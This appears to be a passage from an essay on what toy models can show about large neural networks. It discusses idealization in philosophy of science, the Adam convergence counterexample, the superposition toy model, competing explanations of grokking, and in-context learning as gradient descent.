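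Simon and colleagues also hope to replace this arrangement with a single account of training, representations and final weights, and they see the solvable models as starting points for it. In Weisberg's terms, their long-term aim is Galilean, though current practice looks like multiple models. Theorists have built toy models that are nonlinear in both the weights and the data, but each covers only part of the behaviour. Simon and colleagues say that "no unified framework has emerged" from them.

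### Distortions that pervade a model

Weisberg's scheme works best when we can consider a model's assumptions separately, which Rice argues is often impossible. On what he calls the standard view, a model's accurate parts provide the explanation, and its false parts are harmless because they distort only irrelevant features. He thinks many scientific models cannot be divided this way, and calls them holistic distortions.

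One of his examples is a model of eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic winter. The ducks dive most at the start and end of each foraging period, when strong currents make diving least profitable. Biologists explained this by calculating which strategy would bring in the most energy over a tidal cycle, given the time the ducks need to digest. To treat the best strategy as the result of natural selection, such models assume an infinite population, offspring exactly like their parents and selection pressures that never change. A minimalist defence fails here because it requires the model to get the important cause right, and these assumptions distort selection, which is supposed to be that cause.

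Rice's other main example is the assumption that a material contains infinitely many particles. Physicists use it to explain sudden changes such as boiling, because in the standard mathematics a finite number of particles produces only smooth changes. Rice concludes that the assumption is essential to the explanation, and that no one can separate its contribution from that of the accurate parts.

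Infinite width in neural networks partly supports him. Yang and Hu showed that adding higher-order terms to the kernel theory, the natural way to let an infinitely wide network's features change a little, gives equations that aren't the infinite-width limit of any network in their family. To let features change at infinite width, theorists had to change the scaling, which gave them a different model with a different starting output and different equations.

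But theorists can still remove the infinity itself. In the example with n pairs of weights and an output that starts at zero, the exact kernel is

K = 2√(1 + f²/n)

where f is the slope learned so far. We can therefore calculate the error from treating n as infinite. Rice's objection seems right about corrections within the limit and too strong as a general claim about infinite networks.

He himself proposes that scientists can justify a pervasive distortion by the explanations it makes available, provided that something such as universality connects the model to its target. Most of the justification has to come from this second condition, because the kernel limit made a great deal of mathematics available and still led to the wrong conclusion about pretraining.

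### De-idealization without full reversal

Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan have a more general complaint about de-idealization. They point out that scientists rarely start with a full description of the world and then remove details, so there is usually no series of removals to reverse. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, accept this but think it refutes only an unrealistic version of de-idealization. In their view, a scientist de-idealizes a model by showing that it is close, in the relevant respects, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized.

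They describe several ways to do this. The strictest is to find a parameter that connects the simple model to a better one. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation includes both:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The van der Waals equation reduces to the ideal gas law as a and b go to zero, which shows that the simpler law is reliable at low pressure and high temperature.

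We can do the same for the equal starting weights in the two-weight network. The difference c = w₁² − w₂² stays constant during continuous-time training, and the learned slope u obeys

du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) · (s − u)

With c = 0 this is the original equation. If one weight instead starts at 1 and the other at 0.001, the starting slope is still 0.001, but with a target of 1 the network gets halfway at time 0.60 instead of 3.45, and the plateau is gone. So a small starting output leads to a long wait only if both weights start small.

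Sometimes no such parameter exists. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities inside them resulted from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later used different mathematics to show that singularities arise without perfect symmetry. Luo and Chua count this as de-idealization too, because singularities persist in a more realistic family of models. A result about learning could gain similar support if it held in toy models that make different assumptions.

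The remaining method is to compare a model's predictions with measurements repeatedly and see whether the gap closes as the model improves. In the 1960s, physicists compared how the Ising model and older theories described a fluid at its critical temperature. For one exponent, the older theories gave 3, the Ising model gave about 5.2 and experiments suggested about 4.2, so the Ising model was only slightly closer. Physicists came to trust it because later refinements to both the model and the experiments brought the numbers together. By contrast, the Bohr model of the atom had early successes, but no refinement could remove the discrepancies that followed.

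Luo and Chua also disagree with Rice about infinitely many particles. They cite work on renormalization which shows that a large finite number is enough to account for the sudden changes. Their general approach seems more useful for neural networks than demanding full accuracy or leaving assumptions unchecked, but it depends heavily on what counts as more realistic. Under the kernel scaling, a network of width 10,000 is finite, as real networks are, and extremely close to the infinite one. But it is no more realistic on the disputed point, because its features barely change during training either. The convergence that Atanasov and colleagues measured is better evidence, since they trained networks that do learn features, on real images and text.

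All these checks are for models meant to describe some target. Rohwer and Rice argue that Weisberg's scheme leaves out models with a different aim. Biologists once thought that animals' restraint in fights must have evolved for the good of the species. A simple game between aggressive and timid players showed that selection acting on individuals could also produce it. The game's inventors didn't claim that any real population worked this way. They were asking only whether individual selection could produce restraint, so a more realistic game wouldn't have helped.

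## What can a toy model prove without resembling a large network?

A toy model of a neural network can be useful without describing any real system, as the hawk-dove game between aggressive and timid players is in biology. How closely the model needs to resemble a large network depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

A toy model needs the least resemblance to a large network when it is used to refute a general claim. If someone claims that every problem of a certain kind has a property, a single problem of that kind without the property proves them wrong, however contrived it is. But one exception doesn't show how many others there are or whether anyone will encounter them in practice.

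An existence proof shows that something can happen by producing a case in which it does. It is logically the same as a counterexample, because the case refutes the claim that the thing never happens. AI safety researchers use existence proofs when they build systems that misbehave to show that misbehaviour is possible. Such systems don't show how often misbehaviour happens or how much it matters in practice.

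A toy model can also suggest a cause for something that large networks do, but only if it produces the same behavior through a mechanism that large networks could have. This doesn't show that large networks do have that mechanism, or that the behavior would disappear without it.

### An optimizer that goes the wrong way

Adam is a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2015 and claimed to prove that it converges on convex problems, which have no false minima to get stuck in. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) refuted that claim with a problem that has only one adjustable number, x, restricted to values between −1 and 1.

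The loss changes from step to step, as it does in real training when each step uses a different batch of examples. With C greater than 2, it is

f(x) = Cx on steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, and f(x) = −x on all other steps

Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x. Since C − 2 is positive, the best fixed choice is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent reaches this point because in each cycle it moves C units left and only two right.

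Adam keeps running averages of the recent slopes and of their squares:

m_t = β₁m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g_t  and  v_t = β₂v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g_t²

Here g_t is the slope at step t, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older slopes lose weight in the averages. Adam then changes x by −α_t m_t/√v_t, where the step size α_t shrinks slowly over time. If a step would take x outside the interval, x stops at the endpoint. Dividing by √v_t keeps the steps similar in size whether the slopes are steep or shallow, and this causes the problem.

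Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0, so that m_t is just the current slope, and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). On the steep step, v_t is at least (1 − β₂)C². The C cancels, so the move to the left is at most

α_t / √(1 − β₂)

On a shallow step, v_t is at most β₂C² + (1 − β₂), which equals 2(1 − β₂) for this choice of β₂. Each move to the right is therefore at least α_t/√(2(1 − β₂)). If we ignore the slight decrease in α_t within a cycle, the two moves to the right add up to at least √2 times the largest possible move to the left. So x drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval.

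The table shows one cycle for C = 3 and β₂ = 0.1, once the averages have settled and while x is away from the ends. The moves are in multiples of the step size.

| Slope | v_t | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 3 left | 1.05 left |
| −1 | 1.72 | 1 right | 0.76 right |
| −1 | 1.07 | 1 right | 0.97 right |
| Whole cycle | | 1 left | 0.68 right |

Over every three steps, Adam's total loss is at least 2C − 4 higher than it would be if Adam stayed at −1. Its average excess loss (average regret) therefore doesn't go to zero, although Kingma and Ba had claimed it would.

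The example also shows the mistake in the proof that Adam converges. The proof assumed that α_t/√v_t never grows, but it grows whenever a steep slope fades from the running average v_t. Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, a variant that divides by the square root of the largest v_t so far. For C = 3, every three steps of AMSGrad settle into one move of 1.05 to the left and two of 0.35 to the right, so x goes to −1.

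### Why people kept using Adam

A β₂ of 0.1 is far below the usual 0.95 to 0.999, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some convex problem. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1010 on every 101st step and −10 on the others. Adam went to +1 and AMSGrad went to −1.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used Adam or its variant AdamW with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The theorem covers those settings, yet the models trained successfully, and Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

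The theorem concerns settings that are fixed before a problem is constructed to make them fail. It is compatible with Adam working in practice, where engineers choose settings to suit a given problem. Heilman and Mohanty cite work showing that Adam can converge if suitable settings are chosen after the problem.

Heilman and Mohanty also extended the counterexample by proving that the three-step pattern, with a steep slope just above 2, makes Adam fail for every fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1. AdamW and a newer optimizer called Muon also fail on it. But the harm can be very small. With GPT-3's values of β₁ and β₂, their formulas imply that Adam goes the wrong way on this pattern only if the steep slope is between 2 and about 2.003. At such slopes, +1 is almost as good as −1, and the average excess loss is below 0.002 per step.

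The original counterexample showed that a guarantee people thought they had did not hold, and it identified a situation to watch for, in which large slopes are rare but informative. Reddi and colleagues were trying to explain failures that others had already seen in tasks with very many possible outputs. They also trained small networks on handwritten digits and photographs, where AMSGrad did better than Adam. Those experiments bear more directly on practice than the counterexample, but they were preliminary.

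Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, used another simple convex example to expose an error in AMSGrad's convergence proof, then repaired the proof. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) describes a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad can settle at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby.

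### A counterexample to a kind of proof

Toy models can also show that a method of proof won't work. Large networks can fit training data with random labels, yet they do well on new data when trained on real labels. Many theorists have tried to explain this with uniform convergence. They bound the largest gap between training error and test error over a set of classifiers that training might produce, so the bound applies to whichever one it does produce.

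Uniform convergence bounds the gap between training and test error for every classifier in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed linear classifiers and neural networks for which this approach fails. They made the set as small as they could by including only classifiers that gradient descent outputs, all with a test error below a small number ε. Even then, the bound on the gap is larger than 1 − ε, which guarantees almost nothing.

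For the gap to be that large, some classifier in the set must be right about nearly all new data but wrong about nearly all of some possible training set. This can happen if each input combines a clear signal with a lot of random noise. A classifier learns some of the noise in its training examples, which does little harm on new inputs because their noise is unrelated. But an equally likely training set has the opposite noise in every example, and the classifier can get all of those examples wrong.

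The result refutes the idea that uniform convergence can always explain why gradient descent generalizes. The networks in the examples generalize well, but the result doesn't establish how often real networks are like them. Nagarajan's later *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence may still explain generalization when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained with weight decay.

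The result is also compatible with an older theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution of data.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers often find polysemantic neurons in trained networks, which each respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a trained network would use superposition at all.

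Their network receives n features, compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The weights W and the constants b are adjustable. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the researchers assign to that feature.

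The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. If the features are equally important, the network can store one and always guess the average for the other. Or it can store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is active, this recovers both exactly, because the unwanted output is negative and ReLU turns it into zero. Errors occur only when both are active. If each is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected losses are

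p/3 − p²/4 for storing one  and  p²/3 for storing both

| How often each feature is active | Loss, storing one | Loss, storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.00003 |

Storing both is better when p is below 4/7. Without ReLU, a feature would cause an error in the other's output even when active alone. Elhage and colleagues explain that this is why a network without ReLU never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

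In a larger experiment, networks had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features, so networks can use superposition for computation as well as storage.

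Mathematicians already knew that a list of mostly zeros can often be recovered from a much shorter list of numbers. The new finding was that a simple network can learn to compress and recover such lists through ordinary training. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the basic results, though the Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with other activation functions.

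Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They thought superposition itself would probably carry over but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

### What needed testing in language models

Four years later, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Perhaps the most basic question is whether a layer in a language model represents more features than it has dimensions. They discuss a 2023 study of the Pythia language models, in which single neurons in early layers responded to many unrelated phrases, while the sum of three neurons picked out one compound word almost perfectly. The researchers took this as evidence of superposition but didn't try to show that there were more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues say this remains untested.

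Even if language models use superposition, it may not be the main reason for their polysemantic neurons. A network can have a separate direction for every feature and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions don't line up with single neurons. In other toy models, random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

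Even when researchers can read a feature from a model's activity, it is hard to tell whether the model uses it. In suitable random networks that have not been trained, researchers can read off whether any two features are both present. To show that a trained model relies on such a combination, they have to change the combination in the model's activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

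Researchers using a related toy model predicted that loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows, an exponent of 1. They measured an exponent of 0.91 in publicly available language models, which gives the prediction some quantitative support. But their analysis treated each token as a feature and examined only the models' output layer, so it doesn't establish why the loss falls.

Other results suggest that superposition isn't equally important in every network. A study of one layer in a time-series forecasting network found little sign that the layer needed superposition. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their neurons for each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

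The toy model has still strongly influenced what researchers look for. Elhage and colleagues suggested searching trained networks for overlapping feature directions, and others have since fitted about 34 million candidate directions to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model. That figure is not a count of the model's features, because the researchers choose the number of candidates in advance.

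### How-possibly and how-actually explanation

The superposition toy model gives what philosophers would call a how-possibly explanation of polysemantic neurons, which describes something that could produce them. A how-actually explanation would identify what does produce them in a particular language model. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that the kind of explanation a toy model can provide depends partly on where the model comes from.

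They call a toy model embedded if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. The model of the Sun and a single planet is embedded in Newton's theory, which also lets astronomers calculate how much the omitted planets would matter. Under the right conditions, embedded models can give how-actually understanding.

An autonomous toy model has no confirmed theory behind it. A standard example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, which has two kinds of agents. An agent moves whenever fewer than about 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated even though this rule doesn't require it. But no confirmed theory describes how such mild preferences combine with discrimination and other causes in a real city. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that some autonomous models, including this one, give only "how-possibly" understanding, meaning an understanding of how something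 could happen.

Toy networks don't fit neatly into either category. They resemble embedded models in that the equations of training are known exactly. But the result of training also depends on the data, and there is no comparable theory of the structure of natural text or images. Elhage and colleagues had to choose how often features occur, how important they are and whether they occur independently, so their toy model shows what training can produce under those assumptions. Astronomers can also calculate how much the missing planets matter, whereas no one can yet use the training equations to do this for the details of a large language model that a toy omits. As an explanation of language models, the superposition toy therefore seems closer to the checkerboard model than to the model of the solar system.

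The philosopher James Nguyen replied in 2020 that even autonomous toy models can represent the world accurately if we interpret them modestly. In his view, the checkerboard shows that a city whose residents have mild preferences is susceptible to segregation, even if other forces override that tendency. He thinks such models plausibly give how-actually explanations. On the same reading, the superposition toy shows that narrow layers are susceptible to superposition when features are rare.

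A 2023 response argues that these susceptibilities, though real, need not explain what happened. If someone smashes a package with a massive blow, and a fragile mug packed well inside it breaks, the mug's fragility doesn't explain why it broke. Similarly, the mild preferences of Schelling's agents don't explain why cities are segregated if cities would be segregated anyway. Surveys suggest that many people want more neighbours like themselves than Schelling's agents do, and housing discrimination may produce segregation even without mild preferences.

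This seems right, and it applies to superposition. Language models have polysemantic neurons, and many features of language are rare, but that doesn't show that the neurons are polysemantic because the features are rare. To test this, researchers would have to change how rare the features are, or how much room the model has for them, and see whether the neurons change.

In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), Roberto Fumagalli argues that we can't learn anything about real targets by considering models with no established link to the world. He was responding to philosophers such as Till Grüne-Yanoff, who thinks we learn from the checkerboard model because it undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice.

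Fumagalli's objection has some force against the checkerboard, because its agents aren't people and someone has to argue that people would behave similarly. The objection fails against the Adam counterexample, because Reddi and colleagues ran the real algorithm on a problem that Kingma and Ba's claim explicitly covered. The superposition toy is a real network trained by gradient descent, so it shows something about what such networks can do. Applying the result to language models requires a further argument about their data, and most of the evidence for that argument has to come from the language models.

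## If a toy model shows the same behaviour, does it have the same cause?

When a toy network and a large one both improve suddenly after a long plateau, the plateaus may still have different causes. Similarly, an S-shaped curve alone could not show that a large network learns the way the two-weight network does.

How far a matching curve supports a mechanism depends on what else could have produced it. By Bayes' rule, observing the curve multiplies the odds of mechanism A against mechanism B by

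P(curve | A) / P(curve | B)

If mechanisms A and B would both almost certainly produce the curve, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the match gives us no reason to prefer either. But a researcher who proposes A may not have thought of B. Grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy is near perfect, is one behaviour with many possible mechanisms.

### Grokking and the circuit behind it

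Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small two-layer Transformer to fill in tables, such as the table for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about their order. In one run, the network was trained on half the table and reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. With less training data, the network took longer to generalize. For a table of permutations, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries available for training, removing 1 percent of the data raised the median time by 40 to 50 percent.

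Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. Their one-layer Transformer added numbers modulo 113, after training on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation, much as six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. For inputs a and b, its score for a candidate answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

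cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single k, some wrong answer would score 0.998, but a wrong answer that does well for one k usually does badly for others. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five components from the network's output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything else, it fell by 70 percent. This is strong evidence that the network uses the circuit.

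Because the researchers knew the circuit, they could also see when it formed. The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). The addition circuit then grew until about epoch 9,400, while the test loss hardly moved. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

Even networks that do the same task equally well can work differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes another algorithm for modular addition, and reports that networks switch sharply between the two as width and attention strength vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the various circuits share one abstract algorithm. Both papers could be right, because whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how much detail we include. Someone who wants to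 edit a network's weights needs to know which circuit it has, even if the abstract algorithm is the same.

### Why the jump comes late

The circuit explains how the network adds, but it doesn't fully explain the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay to large starting weights. In their account, solutions that generalize have weights of about a certain overall size, w_c, while many larger settings merely fit the training data. A network that starts at a larger size w₀ quickly finds one of those. The training loss then gives it almost no reason to move, so its weights shrink only through weight decay. If γ is the rate of decay, the size falls as w₀e^(−γt) and reaches w_c at

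t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the wait before the network generalises. Liu and colleagues found roughly this relation over about two orders of magnitude in a Transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied. When they started with smaller weights and held the weights' overall size fixed, grokking almost disappeared.

Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST's handwritten digits, where it doesn't normally occur. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights, multiplying them by 9 in one set of runs. This shows that large weights can delay generalization on real images. The result is only weak evidence about ordinary training on images, which doesn't involve enlarging the weights, and they call the procedure "a bit artificial".

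Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a counterexample to the idea that the weights must shrink for a network to grok. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, with no weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. They think the network first fits the data lazily, using the features it had at the start, and generalizes later when those features change. To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a number α. Raising α makes training lazier without changing the starting weights. Lowering α removed grokking in the MNIST experiment and in the Transformer of Nanda and colleagues. In their view, large starting weights delay generalization because they make training lazy.

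A network doesn't need to learn features to grok, however. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a linear "student" that learns to imitate a linear "teacher" from N random examples, each with d inputs. They count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold. The examples cover some directions in the input space poorly, and errors in those directions barely affect the training loss but count fully towards the test loss. If λ = d/N is below 1, both losses fall smoothly to zero, but late in training the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)². For λ = 0.9, that is about 380. The test loss therefore crosses the threshold later, and for a very strict threshold the delay is

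ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, this gives about 41 steps for λ = 0.1 and about 56,000 for λ = 0.9. Nothing special happens inside the student when its accuracy jumps. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in Gaussian processes as well, a statistical method that involves no network.

Rounding error also affects grokking. It prevents the jump but doesn't cause the delay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied networks that use a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower this loss by scaling up all its scores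 by the same factor, without changing any answers. If there are two possible answers and the right one scores 2 higher, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both scores cuts it to 0.018.

Prieto and colleagues found that after a network fits its training data, its updates point largely in this unhelpful direction, and they attribute the delay to this. The scores keep growing until the right answer's score is about 17 higher than the others. At that point, 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the contribution of the other answers, so the loss is computed as exactly zero and learning stalls.

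"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" tested the two claims separately. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly let networks grok without weight decay, even though their weights grew. Removing the part of each update that points along the current weights let networks generalize without the delay.

### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these accounts are compatible. Large starting weights are one way to make training lazy, and weight decay can push a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses how a network following this sequence quickly approaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts to the rich one. Kumar and colleagues refute only the stronger claim that grokking always requires shrinking weights.

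Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains much of the delay. They add that networks trained with cross-entropy often need weight decay to escape lazy training because their scores otherwise grow until rounding errors stop the learning. The network in Kumar and colleagues' counterexample could escape without weight decay because it was trained with squared error, which rises if the scores overshoot.

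This probably also explains why two experiments seem to conflict. The million-step run of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, yet Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularization. Power and colleagues trained on half the table, and Nanda and colleagues on 30 percent of theirs. Prieto and colleagues showed that with less data, rounding errors set in earlier, sometimes before the network makes any progress on the test data. Weight decay can therefore cause grokking in one experiment without being the general explanation for it.

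The linear student offers an alternative explanation, because it has no features to change and so cannot pass from lazy to rich training. But it can't explain the original result by itself. In its simplest version, without weight decay, the test loss can only fall, while in the division experiment the test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different losses, but the accuracy curves alone would not have shown any difference.

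Two causes of delay can even occur in the same small model. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, took the two-weight network, with weights u and v, and added random inputs that could distract it:

f(x) = uvx₁ + w₁z₁ + … + w_dz_d

The input x₁ is a weak signal of size ε that always reveals the right label, while the inputs z are pure noise. The noise weights w quickly fit much of the training data by chance. The product uv follows an S-curve and grows over a time of order 1/ε. If there are clearly fewer noise inputs than examples, test accuracy doesn't improve until uv grows. If the two numbers are nearly equal, uv can be close to its final value before accuracy improves, because the noise weights still have to fade. Plotting uv and the noise weights separately shows which delay is which.

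### Does grokking happen in language model pretraining?

In the experiments above, networks trained on the same small dataset thousands of times. A language model usually trains on most of its pretraining text about once, so it is less clear what memorizing first and generalizing later would mean for it.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. They then matched groups of texts to similar benchmark questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and found that performance on the questions rose some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model took longer to learn. They call this "local" grokking because there was no single jump for the whole model.

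Li and colleagues' definition of memorizing is a weak point. They acknowledge that the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it, which is already a kind of generalization. They also lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this makes it unclear whether the delay came from pretraining alone.

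Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They divided the pairs according to whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five of the six grammatical patterns that met their criteria, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80 percent accuracy on the pairs with familiar phrases before they reached it on the others. The lag was larger than random divisions of the same size would produce.

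This is cleaner evidence of a delay, but phrases that appear word for word in ordinary text are probably more common and may be easier to learn, and random divisions don't control for that. Muckatira and colleagues also found that the models' representations and attention changed over the same period, but many kinds of learning would cause such changes. Their results show something like the grokking curve, but not that lazy training, shrinking weights or growing scores produced it.

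Other researchers have drawn the comparison more freely. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as the "most direct small-scale analogue" of an abrupt change in how its models form words. Abruptness alone is weak support for that comparison. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a network can show grokking's delayed jump without forming the expected circuit, and that models follow the same reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked. Those experiments used Transformers that share parameters, so the results may not extend to standard ones.

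### Can a Transformer run gradient descent inside a prompt?

In-context learning raises the same problem. A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that a simplified attention layer can do this by carrying out a step of gradient descent.

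Suppose the prompt contains examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the model must predict y for a new input x. A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of size η on the squared error would predict

η(y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x))

Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, computes the same prediction as one step of gradient descent from a weight of zero. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input and by that input's answer, adds up the products and scales the sum by the learning rate η. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and η = 0.1, both methods give 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3, while the right answer is 6. A second layer can apply the same step to the remaining errors, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

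The algebra proves that suitable weights exist, but *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training might still fail to find them. In the toy setting, training seems to find something close. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on many regression problems, the layers learned a version of gradient descent that transforms the inputs to speed up learning.

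Language models lack nearly all the features of this toy model that the algebra depends on. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the account relies on linear regression tasks and on tokens that combine each input with its answer. Practical Transformers also use softmax attention, and nobody trains them specifically to solve regression problems from prompts.

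Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the idea in pretrained language models by comparing the effect of examples in a prompt with the effect of gradient descent on the same examples. The two effects differed in how much they depended on the order of the examples. Order is a good thing to test because the sum above is the same in any order. The difference counts against the simple version of the claim, though the models might still be using a more complicated form of gradient descent.

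### Induction heads and function-vector heads

An attention layer has several heads, each of which looks back at earlier tokens in its own way. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Okafor", the head raises the probability of "Okafor" the next time "Inspector" appears. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued that these heads drive in-context learning. Some of their most direct evidence came from small models with only attention layers, in which in-context learning got worse when they disabled the induction heads.

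Copying does not obviously explain how a model translates a word or gives its opposite. Other researchers have found function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these with induction heads, which do the copying, in language models. Few heads were among the strongest of both kinds, and function-vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers. They then disabled each kind, measured how much worse the models performed, and concluded that function-vector heads are mainly responsible for learning tasks from examples.

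Part of the disagreement is about what counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than early ones. Yin and Steinhardt looked at whether a model gives the right answer after a few examples. Induction heads could cause most of the improvement within a passage and still contribute little to solving tasks. So the toy result may have been correct for small models and for the measure it used, but the term "in-context learning" made it sound like an explanation of how models solve tasks from examples.

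### How to tell mechanisms apart

One approach is to make the same change in the toy and the target and see whether both respond the same way. Kumar and colleagues, for example, could apply the output multiplier α to networks that other people had designed. Such experiments need controls. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares the damage from disabling the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer with the damage from disabling the same number of heads at random.

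The measure of in-context learning can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues found that disabling most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. They suggest that a model that gets worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context, so its score can rise even though the model is worse overall.

A quantitative match between a toy model and a large one is better evidence of a shared cause than similarly shaped curves, because fewer mechanisms predict it. Kumar and colleagues found that grokking in a two-layer network depended on α multiplied by the square of the scale of the starting weights. Doubling the weights should therefore have about the same effect as quadrupling α, which an explanation based on weight size alone would not predict. A single quantitative match can still mislead. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers had already found that the time networks took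 to reach their best test performance was inversely proportional to weight decay. That relation alone can't identify the cause of grokking.

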